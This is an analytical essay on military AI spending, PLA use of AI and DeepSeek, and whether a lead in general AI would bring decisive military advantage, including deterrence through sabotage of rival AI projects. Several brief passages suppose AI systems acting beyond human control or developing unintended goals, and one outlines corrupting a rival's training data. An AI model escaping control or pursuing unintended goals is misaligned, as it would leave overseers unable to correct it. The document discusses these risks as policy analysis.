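A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. The companies would have to report thefts of their models within 72 hours of discovering them, and worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that it was significant.

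### What the budgets can show

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is $1.5 trillion, 44% more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. The table compares the request's main AI and drone items with earlier spending and contracts. The AI figures for 2027 come from *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the drone totals come from ExecutiveGov.

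| Purchase | 2026 budget or existing contracts | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Four contracts, up to $0.8 billion in all | Probably part of $6.8 billion for applying AI |
| Maven Smart System | Contract limit of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | $2.3 billion, shared with the Joint Fires Network |
| AI computing infrastructure | No comparable figure | $46 billion |
| Drones and counter-drone systems | About $25 billion | More than $74 billion |
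| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $0.2 billion | About $54 billion |

The Joint Fires Network is a battle management platform that complements Maven. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and buys drones and other autonomous systems, so its funding probably overlaps with the row above it. The group's figures come from Puresource News, which also reports that the group would have up to five years to commit $53 billion of its total. If that $53 billion were spread evenly, the request would come to about $12 billion in the first year, still more than 50 times the 2026 figure.

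The Pentagon asked for 32 times as much for drones and counter-drone systems as for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together. Software costs much less than hardware, so this gap is a poor measure of how much the Pentagon values drones relative to language models. The Pentagon has to pay for every drone's motors, battery and warhead, while a company can give another thousand people access to a model for little more than the cost of the computing.

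A small contract can be worth a lot. Suppose a $200 million contract for a language model saved each of 80,000 Maven users one hour a week. Over 50 weeks they would save 4 million hours, worth $240 million at $60 an hour, so the contract would pay for itself even without any military benefit. Similarly, the specialized AI software in a guidance module may add little to the price of a drone but determine whether it hits its target.

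The $46 billion for computing is the best sign in the request that the Pentagon expects a lot from general AI. Guidance modules run on small, cheap computers, and training a vehicle detector takes far less computing than training frontier models or running them for a large workforce. The published summary doesn't break down the $46 billion, and some of it may go to simulations or intelligence processing. Even if only half supported general models, that would be ten times the request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network.

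Much of this money depends on Congress passing a special budget bill. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $350 billion through that bill, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The $46 billion for computing and the $53 billion for the autonomous warfare group total $99 billion, so they probably make up nearly all of that item. The Pentagon is therefore seeking funds for its largest investments in both general AI and autonomous weapons from the same uncertain source.

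In the same request, the Pentagon proposed reducing or ending funding for the E-7A radar plane and for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It was prepared to give up some crewed aircraft while it tripled spending on drones, though it may have had other reasons for the cuts.

Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that $70 billion of the drone money would go to existing systems and technologies. That may not be enough, given the problems with Replicator, the Pentagon's last big drone program. Replicator began in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones against China, but it had stalled by 2025, and the Pentagon merged it into the autonomous warfare group. Puresource News reports that Replicator's drones had persistent technical faults and had trouble connecting to the military's command systems.

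## What do China and other military powers expect from AI?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reveals far less about its spending than the Pentagon does. But its theorists write openly about how AI will change war, and its units publish requests for AI products. These sources show fairly clearly that, in the near term, the PLA mostly wants AI to help it find targets and make decisions. It is harder to tell whether China's leaders expect much more from general AI later.

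### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe military modernization in three stages. Mechanization brought advanced machinery, "informatization" connected it through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is now working on the last two together, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

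The PLA wants AI partly to help it find weak points in an enemy's forces. Its theory of victory, which it calls system destruction warfare, is to paralyze an enemy by striking the sensors, networks and command posts on which everything else depends. For example, if ten air-defense batteries get all their warnings from two radars, two strikes can blind all ten. But discovering that the batteries depend on those radars may require combining satellite images, radio intercepts and years of records.

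In a November 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) describe three stages in which AI might change armies. Armies first add AI to parts of the force without reorganizing it. Once they use enough AI, they reorganize around it, with fewer layers of command and more autonomy for machines. In the last stage, the combat system senses, decides, coordinates and improves largely by itself.

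Specialized AI could provide most of the early gains. The last stage seems to need more general AI, because a system that keeps changing its own methods will face problems that nobody trained it for. But Sheng and colleagues don't mention AGI, and their examples of what AI already does well are image recognition, route planning and generating plans.

China and other military powers expect the side that adapts faster to gain an advantage, and they think its lead will grow as a war goes on. The war in Ukraine gives some reason to doubt this, since the two sides keep copying each other's improvements. These powers also want commanders to set rules in advance and let many small units and machines make their own decisions within those rules. People would supervise instead of approving each step, and might eventually have no role in the process. But these powers want a person to take over whenever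 a system has low confidence in its answer, and they warn that one corrupted part could spread errors through the whole network.

Other Chinese officers are more concerned with command. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's army engineering university, wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This benefit is among the hardest to test in peacetime, but it may be the most important one the PLA hopes to get from AI if Biddle is right that skill limits what an army can do with technology.

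PLA Daily has also printed more cautious views, including an October 2026 article that argued that a technical lead doesn't automatically become combat power, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organization, tactics and command. All of these articles are arguments by individual authors rather than orders. But the interest extends to President Xi Jinping, who called in July for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI.

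### What PLA units ask companies for

Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to collect more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

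The targeting requests mostly concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the steps best suited to specialized AI. Units wanted software to recognize submarines by their sound, help torpedoes home in on targets, calculate satellites' orbits and combine images from drones and satellites. One unit asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

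Some requests already involved general models. One unit wanted a language model to gather information for psychological operations, and another wanted "large foundation models" to work together on video, speech, text and code from news and government sources.

The study does not count how many of the 9,000 requests were for specialized AI and how many were for general AI. Many requests were too vague to classify or combined several techniques. The sample ends in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. It therefore probably understates the PLA's current interest in general models.

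Later studies looked for DeepSeek by name. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement documents over six months requesting tools based on its models. If "dozens" means about 50, that is roughly 2% of the 2,250 AI-related requests we would expect in six months based on CSET's sample. The comparison is crude, because the two studies cover different periods and a unit can ask for a language model without naming one. Reuters found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders, but couldn't verify all the tenders Cheung and Lau had seen.

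The requests cover many kinds of work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third, in Anhui Province, wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

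DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a PLA unit can retrain one without the company's permission, and the company can't withdraw it. The PLA can therefore avoid the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. Retraining also makes general and specialized AI harder to tell apart. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had adapted foreign and Chinese language models into specialized intelligence tools.

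PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some claim it is small enough to run on drones. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the army's artillery academy think R1 is too big for small platforms. V3, supposedly more compact, is said to suit such platforms better, though it sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte each, these would fill about 336 gigabytes, far too much for a cheap drone's computer. DeepSeek has released much smaller models, but they are less capable.

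The tenders and patents Reuters found are good evidence that the PLA wants both specialized AI and general AI agents. They are much weaker evidence about what it has in service, because Reuters couldn't establish whether companies had built all the products described in them.

### Is Beijing racing toward AGI?

American companies often claim that China is trying to beat the United States to AGI. OpenAI, for example, has described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030" (ChinaTalk, *An anon asks the question*).

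Part of the dispute is about translation, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, takes it to mean AI with broad abilities that companies can tailor to particular industries. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this reading was safe in 2017 but isn't now. In its March 2026 Five-Year Plan, China promises to "explore pathways" toward *tongyong rengong zhineng* and discusses general-purpose large models separately. Qian is probably right that the term now means AGI, but exploring pathways to AGI doesn't necessarily mean racing to build it.

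Beijing's targets are the best evidence that it puts applied AI first. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports a ministry plan to spread AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028. The government has published no comparable target for AGI, which doesn't appear in the Five-Year Plan's executive summary.

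Spending also differs greatly. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, and VandeHei reports that Chinese developers work with a fraction of American investment. But US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, which weakens the spending gap as evidence of how much China wants AGI. A government that wanted AGI badly but couldn't get enough chips might spend much like one that didn't want it.

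The evidence on the other side comes mostly from scientists and companies. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo. Zheng regards AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models, including putting AI into bodies that can act in the world. This makes the institutes' aims hard to identify from outside, because better robots are useful in factories and armies whether or not they lead to AGI.

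Chinese companies are also working on AI that helps build its successors, which many American developers consider the fastest route to AGI. In February 2026 the company MiniMax claimed that AI was already writing 80% of its new code. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Qian points out that companies have good commercial reasons to automate programming and may do so without mentioning AGI, so counting how often the term appears can mislead.

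Qian calls the Chinese government "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Both could be right, since they are describing different groups.

The Chinese government's view may be changing. VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that China's leaders don't worry much about rogue AI ending humanity. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. Party theorists would have little reason to print this if they expected AI to remain a set of useful tools. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that it didn't call for slowing down.

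Public evidence suggests that Beijing is prioritizing applied AI while supporting AGI research as a longer-term possibility. The distinction between applied AI and AGI may matter less to the PLA than to American analysts. China's leading commercial labs build its most capable models, as McFaul and Bresnick note, and the PLA is already seeking to use those models. It could therefore benefit from a Chinese breakthrough in general AI without running its own AGI program.

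### States with less computing power

Ukraine, Russia, Britain and France can't match American or Chinese spending on computing, and their choices about military AI differ with their circumstances. Ukraine needs working weapons within weeks, so it chooses cheap guidance modules and small models. It would probably make the same choice even if it had far more computing power.

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but some of Russia's clearest technical gains in Ukraine have come from bomb guidance kits, better antennas and copied drone tactics. Sanctions have made advanced chips harder for Russia to get, and a long war favors improvements that factories can produce now.

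Britain is at peace and has time to wait for better evidence. In March 2024 its defense and foreign ministries commissioned a study of military AI's strategic effects. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) reported "deep uncertainty around AI impacts" as one of its most important findings. In that position, it makes sense for Britain to test other countries' frontier models, as AISI does, because this costs much less than building one. Britain can also share American systems. CSET's *Coalition Operations* (2026) found that the main obstacles to using AI decision support in allied coalitions are political or bureaucratic.

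However, sharing creates dependence. A British headquarters that relied on an American model could lose access to it because of a dispute Britain had no part in, like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. To reduce this risk, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 to use models from Mistral, a Paris company, on French-controlled infrastructure. France may have to accept a less capable model, but it is harder for another government to take that model away.

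### Inferring expectations from purchases

An army's purchases are decent evidence of what it wants now, but much weaker evidence of what it expects in ten years. Suppose an analyst thinks the PLA is equally likely to consider specialized AI sufficient or to expect general AI to matter more eventually. In either case, its requests in 2023 and 2024 would probably have concentrated on sensors and targeting, because that technology was more mature. If the probability of this pattern is 95% in the first case and 80% in the second, seeing it raises the probability that the PLA considers specialized AI sufficient from 50% to only 54%.

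Public records also leave out classified programs, which could be much larger. A single secret program could cost as much as all 9,000 requests in CSET's sample. If those requests averaged $50,000 each, they would total $450 million, slightly less than the $480 million limit on Palantir's first contract for Maven Smart System.

China showed off drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, as The Decoder describes. Parades favor hardware because software such as a language model is hard to display. Military theorists, by contrast, can describe a self-improving combat system without having to pay for one, so their articles on doctrine are a better guide to the PLA's ambitions than to its plans.

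The PLA's use of computing power would be much better evidence of what it expects from AI than articles in PLA Daily, because chips are scarce in China and the PLA has to compete with companies for them. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. That is enough for experiments, but developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips. If the PLA began reserving that many for its own general models, that would suggest it expects a lot from them.

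## Would the first state with general AI gain decisive advantage?

Several prominent American writers argue that the first state to reach general AI could pull so far ahead that no rival could resist it. They mostly have in mind superintelligence, or AI far beyond human abilities, which they expect to follow soon after general AI. If they are right, China's leaders are making a serious mistake, because they don't seem to have staked everything on reaching general AI before the United States.

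The argument for a decisive advantage has four steps. General AI automates research, including research on AI itself. This produces better AI, which does research even faster. A small lead in time therefore grows into a large gap in technology. The leading state then uses that gap to field a military capability its rival can't counter.

The argument is right only if all four of its steps are right. If each step had a 70% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have a 24% chance. Its supporters could fairly reply that a 24% chance of domination by a rival justifies a lot of preparation.

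### Wonder weapons and robot factories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for a decisive advantage in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* describes a scenario in which billions of automated scientists and engineers achieve a century of military progress in less than a decade, while robot factories produce billions of drones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

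Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. If AI made research ten times as fast, the leader would gain nine years on its rival every year, so it would build a 20-year lead in 2.2 years and a 30-year lead in 3.3. The estimate of one to three years is about right for a tenfold speedup, but only if armed forces get each advance as soon as researchers make it. The comparison also overstates the role of technology, since Biddle's simulations suggest that Iraqi mistakes explain much of the lopsided result.

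Aschenbrenner's record as a forecaster is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his essay's predictions about computing and energy more convincing than its predictions about politics. The political predictions matter here because the effect of a lead depends partly on how other governments respond to it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a US race for such a monopoly because they expect it to end in sabotage, war or loss of control over the AI.

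Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are more cautious. They list five problems that AGI could pose for national security. Two concern military advantage. "Wonder weapons" could give a large advantage to whoever gets them first, and "systemic shifts" change the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI widely. The other three are that AI could help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction, that AI systems could act beyond human control, and that the race to develop AGI could cause instability.

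A systemic shift might make hiding forces easier than finding them, or make large numbers of weapons more valuable than precise ones. Mitre told senators that the states best able to exploit and manage such changes could greatly expand their influence.

### Could specialized services do the same work?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether automating research requires a general agent. Drexler argued that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could together match a general agent's abilities. A weapons laboratory might use one service to search the literature, another to run simulations and a third to plan tests. Other services would develop new ones as needed.

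The Air Force's MASH trial worked a little like this, but people had to define each tool's job in advance. Drexler answers that developing a new service can itself be a service. That is reasonable, but software that can study an unfamiliar problem and decide what kind of tool would solve it is already close to a general model.

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI see more general systems replacing specialized functions, which counts against Drexler's view, at least as a forecast of what companies will build. Adapting one model is often cheaper than building and connecting 50 services. Recent protein research fits both views, since GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of new proteins and specialized models supplied their sequences.

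Even if Drexler is right, a state might gain a decisive advantage. It might automate its research with many narrow services and gain the same lead as it would with general agents, and a ban on general agents would do little to prevent this.

### How a small lead grows

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Multiplying the two numbers gives the work of a million researchers. The paper's more cautious case assumes that AI progress becomes only ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. That caution makes sense because the copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

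Suppose two states follow the same path six months apart. Each starts at normal research speed, and its speed then doubles every three months.

| Time since the leader began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.4 years | 1.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 92 years | 23 years | 69 years |

As research compounds, the gap in technology becomes enormous, but the rival is still only six months behind. It will reach the leader's current position in six months, although the leader will have advanced further by then. If progress reached a limit, the rival would catch up. Compounding therefore makes each month of delay matter more, but it doesn't by itself make the delay longer.

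A leader could lengthen the delay by getting more chips, keeping its methods secret or sabotaging its rival, though the rival could shorten it by theft. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal their most important methods, or even a finished model. Much of the knowledge also spreads legally. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites open publications, open model releases and researchers who move between countries. It concludes that advantage goes to whoever has the resources to build on a breakthrough and field it fastest.

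Recent leads in AI have been short. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy*, published in April 2026, put the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at two to three months, although people had once assumed it was more than a year. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the gap between major powers to remain too short for the leader to reshape the international order. They add that the leader wouldn't know how large its lead was or how long it would last, so relying on it to start a war would be risky.

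The Zero Energy results suggest that a short lead could still matter if the leading state crossed an important threshold during it. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that commercial labs will keep making and publicizing the breakthroughs, so their argument would be weaker if governments took over the work in secret.

### What six months buys

If a lead lasts L years and AI makes research s times as fast, the leader makes s × L years of progress before its rival gets similar AI. With a six-month lead and a tenfold speedup, the leader makes 5 years of progress while the rival makes half a year.

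But researchers make progress on paper first. If it takes F years to turn a finished design into something troops can use, only designs finished at least F years before the lead ends will arrive in time. The progress that reaches the troops during the lead is

s × (L − F)

or nothing if F is longer than L.

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. By the same calculation, a leader with a tenfold speedup would make 2.5 years of progress in three months, while its rival would make three months of progress.

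| Time from design to use | Progress in use before a six-month lead ends | Progress in use before a three-month lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 months | 3.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 months | 1.7 years | None |
| 1 year or more | None | None |

A short lead in general AI is most dangerous in cyber operations and other work where the finished product is code, because a software update might take only two weeks. The same lead would give almost no advantage in missiles or submarines, which take years to test and manufacture.

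A weapon that takes years to field can still bring an advantage later. Suppose both states need eight years to field a new missile. At the end of its six-month lead, the leader is 4.5 years of progress ahead, and the rival, now also working ten times as fast, makes up that progress in 5.4 months. The leader's missile enters service only 5.4 months before the rival's, and the rival has had years to prepare for it. If the rival could field its own missile in seven years instead of eight, its missile would enter service first.

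These examples rest on two assumptions that favor the leader. The first is that AI speeds up research tenfold. If slow experiments hold research to 3.3 times its normal speed, a six-month lead gives at most 1.7 years of progress. The second is that the leader puts its AI to work on weapons immediately. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would take to redirect its country's computing power in an emergency, which they call "compute mobilization latency". If that took two months, a three-month lead would leave one month of research at tenfold speed, or ten months of progress.

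### From an idea to an armed force

Fearon doubts that AI can remove most of the delay between an idea and its use. Even if AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people would still have to build factories, choose production methods and make what Fearon calls "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The armed forces would then have to make thousands more about training, maintenance and command. The people involved want different things, and each knows facts that the others don't.

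Aschenbrenner replies that AI and robots will take over much of this work too. That could eventually shorten the delays greatly, but today's factories would have to build the first robots. Agents could also draft plans and find compromises much faster than committees do. They couldn't force an admiral to give up a ship the admiral wanted to keep, but a president who feared a rival's lead enough probably could.

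Fearon concludes that AI's most important military benefits may go to the state that uses it to make its defense industry radically more efficient. Such an advantage builds up over years and depends on government and society as much as on the AI.

The history of electricity gives some reason to doubt that the first state with general AI would gain a decisive advantage. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed military effects, which favor countries whose civilian industries have already adopted the technology. Pruet and colleagues, who are much more optimistic about AI, also note that factories at first used electricity as a direct substitute for central mechanical power.

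AI can spread much faster than electricity did because it doesn't need new wiring in every building. According to Pruet and colleagues, about one person in ten used large AI models by early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. But a person can start using a chatbot without changing anything else about their work. The Pentagon made models available on GenAI.mil within months, yet one official there couldn't connect them to an email inbox.

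Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn argue in their 2025 essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that the United States should focus on adopting the AI it already has instead of chasing superintelligence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Horowitz and Radha Plumb, who once ran the Pentagon's AI office, expect adoption to decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the current AI race. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a cybersecurity executive and former intelligence official, says that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side uses AI better in operations.

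Militaries will probably find AI harder to adopt in physical systems such as drones than in office software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) studied the US military's barriers to adopting autonomous drones, drawing on interviews in the Pentagon, the defense industry and Ukraine's armed forces. It found that AI use is already growing in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects adoption in physical autonomous systems to be more difficult.

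Schmidt, who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, has also co-written a newspaper article with Selina Xu urging people to stop obsessing over AGI, as Programmable Mutter notes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. These positions are compatible because a state can believe both that superintelligence would be dangerous in a rival's hands and that the state itself gains more today from using existing AI.

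A military that has already connected its data and trained its staff would also be quicker to use a superintelligent model if one arrived. Adopting current AI is therefore worthwhile whichever side is right about AGI. The disagreement matters most for resources such as chips, which a country can use either to train the next model or to run the current one for its armed forces.

### A rival that fights back

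Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the last step of the argument, that the leader fields something its rival can't counter, underestimates how hard it is to beat a competent enemy. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) points out that armies learn to be unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to decide whether to attack in the north or the south, even a perfect intelligence can guess correctly only half the time.

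A general who decides where to send troops by flipping a coin is unpredictable only until they start moving. An opposing army with excellent sensors and fast-moving reserves could wait to see where they went instead of guessing. So the value of superior intelligence in a case like this depends on sensors, vehicles and distances as well as on the AI.

Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Germany's plan worked, but French and British generals could have encircled the attackers if they had understood it sooner. Weisiger argues that AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have been a gamble. A new military AI might also have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit.

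Enemies develop countermeasures, as both sides do in Ukraine. Modern armies have so much firepower that no machine would survive for long in a war between them. An army with AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and vehicles, and its factories' output would limit what the AI could achieve. Weisiger expects AGI to give a large advantage over a poorly prepared army but a smaller one over an advanced army that lacks AGI, partly because militaries will get many of the benefits of fast AI before anyone reaches AGI.

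This is a convincing case that a lead of a few months wouldn't bring an easy victory on land. It is less convincing against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which the lead lasts several years and one side's factories outproduce the other's many times over, because an army that can replace its drones a hundred times as fast as its enemy doesn't need them to survive for long.

Weisiger considers cyber operations the most plausible place for AGI to greatly outperform people, and the lead-time arithmetic supports this view. But Weisiger still expects a cyberattack to fall well short of leaving an enemy defenseless, because AGI can't reliably reach machines disconnected from all networks.

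### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

The answer depends largely on how AI's abilities grow as developers add computing power. Pruet and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, abilities improve gradually. In the second, they jump, so a small lead in reaching a threshold could be decisive. The third case, "spiky" AI, falls between these. Such AI is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

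To show why the difference matters, Pruet and colleagues imagine a state that is permanently behind and can either wait or attack the leader's AI project. Suppose the state would lose 100 points if the leader came to dominate it, and 20 points from retaliation and other damage if it attacked.

| How the leader's AI improves | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of an attack that surely works |
|---|---|---|
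| Gradually, with a loss of 5 points | 5 | 20 |
| Abruptly, with a 40% chance of domination | 40 | 20 |
| Unevenly, with a 40% chance of a 30-point loss | 12 | 20 |

With these invented numbers, the state attacks only in the abrupt case, and only if the attack is likely to work more than half the time. If it worked exactly half the time, the state would expect to lose 20 points from attacking plus half of the original 40, which is the same 40 it would expect to lose by waiting.

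AI's recent jump in hacking ability looks most like the uneven case. But Pruet and colleagues note that models have tended to improve at math, coding, writing and other tasks at about the same time. If that continues, the first state to cross one important threshold is likely to be the first to cross many others, and the uneven case would look more like the abrupt one.

### Planning further ahead

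Pruet and colleagues use military planning to show how a gradual improvement could have an abrupt effect. They define a planner's depth as the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Some moves look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later, so a planner with too little depth chooses them.

Suppose a retreating army leaves a bridge standing. Its enemy captures the bridge, sends a brigade across and orders it forward. The retreating army then destroys the bridge, and the brigade runs out of fuel. A planner that looks only three decisions ahead would expect the advance to succeed, because destroying the bridge is the fourth decision. Looking four decisions ahead is enough to avoid this trap, and looking ten ahead gives no further advantage here.

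Planning further ahead can take much more computing power. If a planner has ten options at each decision and checks every combination, three decisions give 1,000 sequences and four give 10,000, so looking one decision further takes ten times as much computing power. A good AI would ignore most of the bad options and look further, but its predictions would still be uncertain. If it predicted each step correctly 90% of the time, it would get a chain of four steps right 66% of the time and a chain of ten only 35% of the time.

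Planning further ahead could plausibly give one side a sudden advantage in some operations, especially in logistics, where planners can calculate fuel and distances quite accurately. It is a weaker reason to expect that side to outthink its enemy throughout a war, because the enemy may lack the fuel to carry out a trap it had planned, or may make a mistake that no planner foresaw.

### Deterrence by sabotage

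Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rivals would attack an AI project that threatened to dominate them. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state would have little reason to seek a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would have to expect others to disable its project before it succeeded.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state starts by spying on the project. It might then sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data or by making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply. The next steps are missile strikes on datacenters, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

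Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. A developer could bury its datacenter, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. To reduce the risk of a state bombing a datacenter that only runs a consumer chatbot, they want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large datacenters far from cities and allow inspections.

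The standoff would be less stable if projects became harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be very dangerous. Progress in AI may make sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects, but developers can now use their own models to find and repair many such flaws.

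Secret sabotage is also difficult to deter. Mueller, a RAND political scientist, notes that a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attack if the attacker expects to stay hidden. Equal retaliation might not work either, he argues, because the state that is behind has less to lose and might gladly accept the exchange. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which could turn a damaged training run into a much larger conflict.

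Mueller adds that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy the research China hoped to steal.

Whether states sabotage one another depends on what their leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. AI companies, however, have an incentive to exaggerate it, because bold claims attract investors.

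*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they changed. If a rival gained a lead of several months, the United States would have time to prepare for its new weapons while the rival worked to field them.

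## Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state that used a lead in AI to field better weapons would still have to fear a rival that could destroy its cities. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, driving them around on trucks or keeping bombers in the air.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon explains why this capability limits what a conventional lead can achieve. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's population. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, so without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally it would be almost helpless against a determined major power. Its nuclear weapons make its regime fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match,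 which depends on size and skill. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival can accept more of that risk than a much stronger government with less at stake.

AGI could still help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed defender doesn't consider vital. But to gain a decisive advantage over a major nuclear power, the state would have to remove the threat of retaliation.

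### Fearon's argument

One way to remove the threat of retaliation is a disarming strike, which would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and people would have to go right. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so an AI planning it could not check its predictions against daily results, as an AI managing air traffic can. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that a disarming strike would work.

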